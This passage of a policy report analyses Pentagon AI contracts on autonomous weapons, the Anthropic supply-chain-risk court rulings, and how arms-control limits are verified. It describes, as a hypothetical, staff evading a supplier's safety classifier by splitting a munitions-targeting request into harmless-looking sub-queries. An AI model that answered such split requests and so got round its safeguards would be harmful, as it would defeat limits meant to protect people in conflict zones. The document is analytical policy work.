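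After three days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance. It states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", and that the department understands this to cover commercially acquired data. The Pentagon was therefore willing to sign firmer terms than "all lawful purposes" in at least one of the two areas Anthropic cared about. The published update did not change the weapons clause.

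OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one. Anthropic's contract had a firmer ban on autonomous weapons, but OpenAI kept more technical control, because it can change its filters from day to day, while Anthropic has no access to a model in a closed network. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic and accepted OpenAI, even though OpenAI could more easily interrupt service. At least in February, the department seems to have cared more about who decides what the contract permits than about who could switch the system off.

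Most of the information about other suppliers comes from the press. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes, which would make the law the only limit on their use. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that Google's system is not intended for autonomous weapons, and should not be used for them, without appropriate human oversight and control. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI's new owner, SpaceX.

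### Four kinds of clause

Suppliers proposed or accepted four kinds of terms, which differ most when the government changes its own rules or disagrees with the supplier about a particular use.

| Kind of clause | Example | If the government changes its directive | If the sides disagree about a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | Anthropic's two exceptions | The clause stays the same | The customer can go ahead, and the supplier has to object, terminate or sue |
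| Promise to obey law and policy | OpenAI's weapons clause | The limit moves with the directive, unless the contract fixes an earlier version | The government interprets its own policy first |
| Technical safeguard kept by the supplier | OpenAI's cloud deployment and classifiers | The safeguard stays until the supplier changes it | The system refuses, and the customer has to persuade the supplier or replace it |
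| Statement of intent | Google's reported wording | The meaning of "appropriate" is likely to move too | The customer decides |

OpenAI disputes part of the table's second row. It says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the present standards would still apply if those laws or policies changed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from the published language, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that OpenAI appears to be wrong.

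The wording supports them on the most important point, that the requirement for human control can change with Pentagon policy. Only the sentence on testing gives a date for the Pentagon's directive, 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control gives no date, so a reader would normally take it to mean the policy in force when somebody uses the system. American courts are also reluctant to find that the government has contracted away its power to change the law unless the contract says so unmistakably. Parties can still make an old standard a term of their contract. OpenAI may have done so in an unpublished passage, but the published clauses don't do so clearly.

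The remedies for a breach are also weaker than they look. OpenAI notes that it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but the standard disputes clause in US government contracts requires a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. The Pentagon often buys AI through more flexible agreements that need not contain this clause, so a supplier should check which kind it is signing.

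### One request under each clause

Suppose a brigade has forty loitering munitions over a valley and wants to connect them to a language model. The model would receive every radar emission they detect, compare it with the target profile, assign a munition to each match and order it to dive. One officer would watch a screen and could stop all forty munitions at once, but nobody would approve individual attacks. Under the Pentagon's directive, this would be an autonomous weapon supervised by an operator.

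Under a flat prohibition on autonomous weapons, the brigade is not allowed to connect the model. If the ban covers only "fully" autonomous weapons, the brigade can argue that its officer with the stop button keeps the weapons from being fully autonomous, and Anthropic could answer that one person can't supervise forty dives. A new directive would not affect this dispute, because the contract doesn't depend on the directive. A commander who wanted to be sure the use was allowed would have to ask the company for an exception, which is the phone call Michael objected to.

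Under a *promise to obey law and policy*, the brigade's lawyer has to find a rule that requires human control. If senior officials approve the swarm under the directive, the lawyer can conclude that no policy requires human *control* of each attack, so the clause permits the connection. If the Pentagon then revises the directive to exempt supervised swarms from senior review, the brigade needs no approval, even though the contract hasn't changed. But if OpenAI is right that the 2023 version still applies, the brigade would still need senior officials to sign off, though the department no longer requires them to.

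With a *technical safeguard*, the supplier acts first. Its classifier recognises a request to assign munitions to targets and blocks it, even if the directive allows it. The brigade could try to get round this by splitting the task. Staff would ask in one request whether two signals match and in another for a ranking, then use ordinary software to turn the answers into orders. A stricter classifier would catch more of these requests but also block more legitimate work. If it wrongly blocked one request in a thousand and the staff sent 50,000 a day, they would lose 50 legitimate answers daily, some perhaps urgent.

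OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, which its contract does not cover. That is true of a munition that has to operate without a communications link. In this example the links work, so a model in a distant data centre can direct the swarm. Cloud-only deployment gives an army good reasons not to build such a weapon, because it would be slower and easier to jam, but the army could still build it.

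Under a *statement of intent* like Google's, the brigade would decide for itself whether one officer with a stop button is appropriate oversight. If it decided that this was enough, it could connect the model. Google could protest, but it reportedly has no veto. Such wording can still help a court interpret an unclear term, and employees and legislators can quote it.

A supplier that wants its clause to survive a change of policy can attach the 2023 directive to the contract and provide that later versions apply only where they are stricter. It can define supervision by a number, for instance no more than two munitions per operator. It can also list the permitted exceptions in advance, such as fire against incoming missiles, so that nobody has to seek approval during an attack. The contract should name the person who settles disagreements and state whether the disputed use continues in the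 meantime. These terms would have met the narrower complaint about real-time approval, though they would not have satisfied a department that refused every restriction beyond the law.

### The Pentagon's rules on contract language

Besides demanding any lawful use, the January strategy creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so on its face the board could waive parts of it. A contract clause that depends on what policy requires might then lose its effect for a particular project without any public revision of the policy. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully follow their users' intentions. LexBlog noted that the department had not yet released the standard contract wording.

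In June the President extended the policy to all national-security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that when the forces depend on an AI system, no company can prevent its use, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. To the extent the law allows, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

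A classifier that the supplier runs and updates may conflict with this order because it can prevent a use. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" could qualify the whole list or only the modifications. If they qualify the whole list, a supplier could keep a filter that the government has approved. If they qualify only the modifications, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack is the kind of capability that agencies must remove.

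Civilian agencies may get similar terms. On 6 March the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, issued a draft clause on AI. The draft would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and would not allow the system to refuse work because of the supplier's policies. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) says the clause would go into all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* adds that it would also affect contractors who use another company's AI.

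The policies that OpenAI's clause refers to are changing. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage on autonomy describes the future of targeting and doesn't authorize anyone to build anything. But a supplier whose limit depends on department policy may have to follow documents the public can't read.

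The President's memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for the pending update of the directive and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Annual review would help the directive keep up with a fast-changing technology, but a two-year contract tied to whatever policy is in force could end with a different weapons clause than it started with.

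The January strategy rules out a flat ban on a lawful use, and the June memorandum discourages safeguards that only the supplier controls. A promise to obey current policy and a statement of intent are weaker limits, but both documents allow them.

### Procurement as a place to make policy

Critics argue that procurement is the wrong place to decide how an army may use AI. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, made this case in Lawfare in March 2026. A contract binds two parties, who negotiate it without public debate, and its protections end when it does. Enforcement depends on what the supplier can see and on whether it is willing to confront an important customer. Civilians whom a mistaken strike might kill have no rights under the contract.

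Under the rivals' contracts, the same brigade, in the same valley and among the same people, could be subject to one rule on autonomous attacks when it uses OpenAI's model, another when it uses Google's, and perhaps none beyond the law when it uses Grok. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by asking the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, but common terms that a few companies negotiate are still not a public rule.

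Setting limits through procurement is quick, and the supplier often knows best where its product fails. Armies already accept operating limits from the makers of engines and explosives without regarding them as a veto. The Pentagon can reply that an engine maker explains when the engine will break and leaves the risk to the commander, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid the use. Anthropic's argument about reliability resembles the engine maker's warning, but its argument that some uses undermine democratic values is a different kind of claim, and a contract between a company and a ministry is a poor way to settle it.

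The Pentagon agrees with these critics that private contracts should not determine military policy, but it concludes that suppliers should drop their limits and let the department decide. Many of the critics would rather Congress wrote the limit. The District Court declined to choose between the company's policy and the department's. It treated the Pentagon's freedom to buy from another supplier as beyond dispute, and considered only whether the government could lawfully take further action against a supplier that refused.

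## When a government rejects a supplier's limit: the Anthropic court cases

A government that rejects a treaty limit can stay out of the treaty, but one that rejects a supplier's limit has to buy from another supplier or make the first one drop the limit. American law provides tools for both, and the Trump administration threatened or used most of them against Anthropic within ten days. Two courts have since issued conflicting rulings on its actions.

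### From cancelled contracts to compulsion

A government's mildest response is to stop buying from the supplier, whether by ending the contract, letting it expire or choosing another vendor. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so.

An agency can also exclude a company from future work, usually through debarment, which generally gives a contractor accused of misconduct a chance to respond first. Congress has created faster procedures for products that might endanger government systems. A supply-chain-risk designation under these laws can keep a product out of covered defence work even if another contractor supplies it.

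A president might go further and tell every agency to stop using a company's products, and a department might press its contractors to cut ties with the company. Neither step is necessarily legal.

Compulsion would instead keep the supplier and remove the limit. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It applies most clearly to goods that a company already sells. Using it to make an AI developer supply a model on terms it has refused, or retrain the model, would raise harder questions. Hegseth threatened on 24 February to invoke the act but never did, so neither court had to answer these questions.

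The administration did use exclusion and the wider bans. On 27 February, President Trump issued an order to all agencies that gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a caterer that fed an army base from using Claude to plan its menus. On 3 March, Hegseth signed two formal designations under different laws, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

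Other agencies acted quickly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Since it had expected only several hundred million from the public sector, most of that loss would have come from private customers.

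Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon also ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, reports that the Pentagon cancelled them. But in California, the government argued that the harm to Anthropic was limited partly because the government had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

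### Two laws with different definitions

Each designation rests on its own definition of a supply-chain risk, and the differences in wording explain much of the split between the courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
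| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Information-technology products that agencies buy |
| Where a supplier can challenge a designation | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that global supply chains would let counterfeit parts or malicious code into defence systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also applies to civilian agencies.

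Both laws required Hegseth to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Under section 4713 he also declared an urgent national-security interest and acted before Anthropic could respond, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 9 March the company sued in San Francisco over the President's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, and in Washington over the section 4713 designation.

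### Judge Lin's ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held no trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacks. A company that openly insists on a contract term, and offers to leave if the customer won't accept it, does not resemble an adversary planning sabotage. The government replied that Anthropic's hostility in the press, and one executive's question about a military operation, suggested the company might turn to sabotage if it lost the argument. Lin found nothing in the record to support that inference. She noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

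The government had also abandoned its most alarming claim, that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment, swore to this on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude and decides when to install it, though testing may miss a hidden flaw, as it may with any developer's model.

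Lin applied a three-part test to Anthropic's claim of retaliation for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Michael's memorandum was direct evidence of motive. In it, he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

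The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and faced no penalty until it rejected the contract language. The timing fits that explanation, because the refusal and Amodei's public statement came within a day of the measures. But the department had accepted the same two limits since it began using Claude, and Lin found no sign of distrust in the record from before the dispute became public.

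She also relied on an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The email is strong evidence that Michael did not fear sabotage. It is weaker evidence of retaliation for speech, since a department that cared only about the clause might also keep bargaining while it applied pressure. Bargaining pressure would not have justified the designation, though, because section 3252 allows one only to protect national security, not to improve a negotiating position. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

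Courts give the government more room to penalise a contractor's speech than a private citizen's. Lin held that this looser standard did not apply, because the government's orders to every agency and to private companies went well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that standard.

The department had also skipped steps meant to keep a secretary from misusing the law. Hegseth sent several congressional committees identical notices that did not discuss the less intrusive measures he had considered. A regulation required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. His memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

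Lin held separately that Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a security risk and barred it from federal work. A hearing could have helped, because Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon installs it.

The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors, and it did not defend the order. But Lin rejected the claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no steps or only interim ones. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

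### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The case in Washington went differently from the start. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* stresses that the judges had not yet decided who was right. But they had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

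Anthropic told the court that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed more concerned about what the model might do by itself. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

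On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined it. The main question was whether a developer can "manipulate" its own product by training it to refuse certain tasks.

Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the definition show that the law is aimed at people with bad motives. The majority instead read "manipulate" neutrally, as close to arranging or controlling something, and concluded that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The quotation appears in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on the company's later petition. On this reading, a developer manipulates a model when it trains it to refuse a request, even if the developer announces the restriction and means well.

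The wording gives this interpretation some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" rather than "adversary," the older law's term, and it included extracting data, which a person can do without malice. But every AI developer arranges and controls how its model behaves. If "manipulate" covers all of that, the definition hardly narrows the law, and suppliers have to rely on the requirements that the risk be significant and the exclusion necessary. Courts usually defer to the Pentagon on both.

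The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's judgment, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

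Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about tampering after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It found that the department satisfied due process by promptly telling the company its reasons and letting it contest them afterwards. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. The majority treated any procedural shortfalls as harmless because a hearing beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

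Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's interpretation, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

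She objects to the weakest part of the ruling. A department that wants to avoid unpredictable refusals can decline to buy the model. The designation adds a security label and a rule for other contractors, and the majority's definition lets a secretary impose both whenever a supplier insists on a restriction. Katsas's concern about refusals in combat is still reasonable, because an air-defence crew with seconds to act can't rephrase a request.

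### Whether both courts can be right

The two readings of the statutes are compatible, since a supplier may "manipulate" a product without being an "adversary". The courts' views of the facts are harder to reconcile.

Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training. Lin described the limits on the Pentagon's use as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. These statements can both be accurate if Lin meant the installed model and Katsas meant the next one. They also gave different weight to past refusals. The incident the government stressed in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Refusals by that version are poor evidence of how the national-security version would behave, though they show that Anthropic trains models to refuse.

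The courts disagree more sharply about motive, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the President's order and the contractor boycott, which both used openly punitive language, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion. But Lin found the section 3252 designation retaliatory as well. In her court, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as an admission that signing the contract would not have spared the company. If she was right, the refusal to sign can't fully explain the exclusion.

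The majority's approach to procedure is uncomfortable because it gives officials who decide in advance less to fear from breaking the rules. The government told Lin that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". She replied that better information might still have changed his mind. If a court instead accepts that nothing would have changed it, the court can conclude for that reason that skipping the hearing did no harm.

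The ruling is also in tension with the D.C. Circuit's own decision five weeks earlier. In a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the court held that the Pentagon must normally warn a company and hear its answer before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no principled difference between that label and Anthropic's.

### The request for rehearing and the bans in force

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court ("en banc"). According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation. On 18 November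 the government opposed the request, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026).

While the petition was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, since the full court rarely rehears cases. But the government's claim that little is at stake is hard to accept, because the majority's definition could apply to any company that sells software to an agency.

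| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | In force |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened it but never used it |

The remaining designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy it. In practice, though, a manufacturer that uses the same software tools for an airliner and a fighter may find it easier to drop Claude from both than to separate the two kinds of work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create such risks.

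The legal position could change again. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, which paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the D.C. case, the designation will remain in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

### What the rulings leave open

Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough to direct them. Lin recorded Anthropic's doubts about reliability as part of the negotiation, but she could rule on retaliation without deciding whether those doubts were correct. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably distrust a product with restrictions, not whether an army should want those restrictions. Neither ruling changes whether a commander may use an autonomous weapon.

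The rulings also don't invalidate usage policies. A supplier may still write a limit, and a customer that signs it may still be bound by it. Neither court said the Pentagon has to accept such a limit. The dispute between the courts is therefore irrelevant to a ministry that only wants a different supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's interpretation will still matter more to future suppliers than Lin's. Companies must challenge section 4713 designations in that court, where the majority's definition binds later panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's opinion may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them. A secretary who wants to exclude a supplier over a restriction now has an obvious reason to use section 4713 alone and to keep complaints about the supplier's public statements out of the memorandum.

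### Two hypothetical suppliers

Suppose one AI company refuses all military work. A second company sells an army a model that ranks enemy radars, but has trained the model never to assign munitions to them. The second company states this restriction on the first page of the contract.

The first company has put nothing into the army's systems that it could manipulate, so neither designation law gives the government an obvious way to act against it. Even Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backs the Pentagon, wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). If the President told all agencies to boycott the company because of its criticism, Lin's reasoning would protect it. The company would still be vulnerable if a contractor built its commercial model into a defence product, which would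 make section 4713 relevant again, or if the government tried to compel a sale under the Defense Production Act.

Under Lin's reading of section 3252, disclosure is a good defence for the second company, because a restriction printed on the first page is the opposite of covert sabotage. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, disclosure makes no difference to whether the company has "manipulated" the model. The Pentagon would still have to show a significant risk and a need for exclusion. Against Anthropic, it could cite refusals and a disputed operation. It has no such evidence against the second company yet, but it will have something similar the first time the model wrongly refuses to rank radars because a request mentions a strike.

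A company that sells the army most of what it wants thus faces more legal risk than one that sells it nothing. The government can defend this result, since a product that an army doesn't own can't fail in battle. But a supplier may respond by refusing military work altogether or accepting every use, because either choice carries less legal risk than a partial limit.

OpenAI's filters also control what its system will do, so they would seem to fit the majority's definition of "manipulate". The Pentagon has less reason to call them a threat because it agreed to them, but its agreement doesn't change how they work. A supplier with an approved restriction therefore depends on the Pentagon's continued approval.

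The second company could reduce its exposure by keeping the restriction in the contract but not training the model to follow it. It could also let the army test the model for refusals and promise to install no update without approval. These terms would address much of Katsas's concern about a system that fails to engage. But the company would have no technical means of enforcing the written restriction, and would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

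## Checking whether a limit is kept

Breaches of a treaty between rival states may be as hard to detect as breaches of a company's ban when the company can't monitor how its model is used, because most of the evidence about an autonomous attack is on the attacker's computers.

### What an inspector would have to observe

Suppose the loitering munition from the valley has two modes. In one, an operator watches video and confirms each target. In the other, the munition picks a radar by itself and dives. A rule that permits only the first mode gives an inspector in a hangar nothing to look for, since the aircraft, camera, warhead and radio are the same in both. To find out whether a particular attack kept the rule, the inspector would need to know:

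- which software version the munition carried and which modes it offered
- which mode the crew set at launch, and whether anything changed it in flight
- what target profile, area and time limit the staff entered
- what the operator saw, when he confirmed the target, and whether the radio link worked at that moment

The munition's explosion usually destroys its memory. The remaining data is in the ground station, which is controlled by the army that the inspector suspects.

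Outside evidence rarely shows whether a limit was kept. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described attacks on retreating forces by weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, and said that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not show which mode was used or whether the drone had killed anyone by itself. Many newspapers nevertheless reported this as the first autonomous attack on people. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. Wreckage could confirm the type of drone, but not whether an operator had chosen the target.

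A rule about capability is easier to inspect than a rule about use. The GGE's description is a rule about capability and covers the munition in either mode, so an inspector could test for the autonomous mode on a range. The inspector could also record a cryptographic hash of the software, a short string calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching hash on a later visit would show that the program was the same on both days, but not what the army had installed in between, and an update takes minutes. Armies would also resist giving foreigners access to the software, because an enemy who knows how a munition recognises a radar can learn to fool the munition.

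### Chemical inspectors and CCW paperwork

Unlike the CCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), it verifies that states destroy their declared stockpiles, regularly inspects military and industrial sites, and monitors trade in the chemicals on the convention's lists. Funding limits how much of this it can do. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026), the UK government supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", which implies that the number had fallen.

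A party that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, inspectors may go to any facility in the suspected state, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, so the accused government can't veto it. But by 2021 no party had requested one. Governments may fear accusing another state and finding nothing, or becoming the target of the next request.

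Syria shows that inspectors can find out a lot but can easily arrive too late. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that since March 2025 its staff had visited 20 locations, taken 19 samples, interviewed experts from the old chemical weapons programme and received more than 50,000 pages of documents in a single delivery. One sample contained a chemical warfare agent and its decay products. Yet 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declarations remained open, some after more than a decade.

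In August 2025 former weapons experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, but security problems delayed the visit until 27 January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. The cylinders disappeared even though a new government had let the inspectors in and was helping them. The inspectors still found empty storage tanks to sample and scrap metal to examine, whereas a munition that returns to its permitted mode leaves no such physical evidence.

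The OPCW also depends on its members to start many inquiries. Its Director-General told the council that the organisation had no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. It confirmed that battlefield samples from Ukraine contained a riot-control agent, but unlike in Syria, it has no standing mandate to name the perpetrators.

The CCW relies on reports that governments write about themselves. The parties created this system in 2006. *Strengthening Transparency*, from the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), describes the report as an annual requirement for every party, due by 31 March. Most parties don't comply. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024) counted 55 reports from 126 parties by 31 August 2024, or 44 per cent, and only 30 had arrived by the deadline. The average yearly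 rate since 2007 is 38 per cent, and the highest was 48 per cent, in 2022. Forty parties have never filed a report, and three, all European, have filed one every year.

On the forms, parties report how they have spread knowledge of the convention among their troops and civilians, what they have done to meet technical requirements, what laws they have passed, and how they have cooperated with others. The forms do not cover how a party used a weapon in any particular attack. In 2024, 44 of the 55 reporting parties reported nothing new about their laws. Parties may also keep their reports from the public, as five did that year. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025) describes a unit with only two posts, which sends reminders, maintains the database and publishes reports when the parties that submitted them agree.

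If states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons, they could at least write a more useful reporting form. It might list the weapons that have an autonomous mode, the targets and environments for which the army has approved that mode, and the date of the last legal review. A false entry would then give other parties something specific to challenge. Even full reporting would not show how a particular munition operated in a particular attack.

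### Legal reviews inside defence ministries

For most states, the closest thing to an inspection is their own legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty also applies to weapons bought abroad, so an importer can't simply rely on the exporter's legal review. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy, and the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

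The protocol leaves the procedure to each state. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry it out. Sweden uses a delegation of lawyers and military, medical and technical experts. Only a minority of parties are known to have a standing procedure.

Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether an army can direct it at a specific military objective, and whether its effects would spread beyond that objective. They judge the weapon as the army expects to use it, and may approve it with conditions. For the radar-hunting munition, a reviewer would want to know the error rate for each type of terrain, how the weapon behaves when it loses its communications link, and the largest area and longest flight for which the test results hold.

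Software makes limits harder to check because a reviewer approves a particular version. A new target profile or a retrained model can change what the weapon hits without changing its name or casing. Unless somebody decides which updates need a fresh review, the original approval may cover a version that is no longer in use. Even a careful review ends before the attack begins, so it can set a 40-minute limit but can't show that a commander kept to it.

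Governments rarely publish the results of their Article 36 weapons reviews, and the article doesn't oblige them to. A useful review contains the weapon's range, weaknesses and failure rates, along with legal advice and the manufacturer's secrets. These are good reasons to withhold much of the file, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a review took place, its date, the version it covered and the conditions it imposed. A supplier could ask for these four facts in a contract before its model goes into a weapon.

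### What a supplier can see

A company can see the most about how its model is used when it runs the model itself. The table shows what it can normally see without the customer's help, although a contract can limit this further.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What it can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
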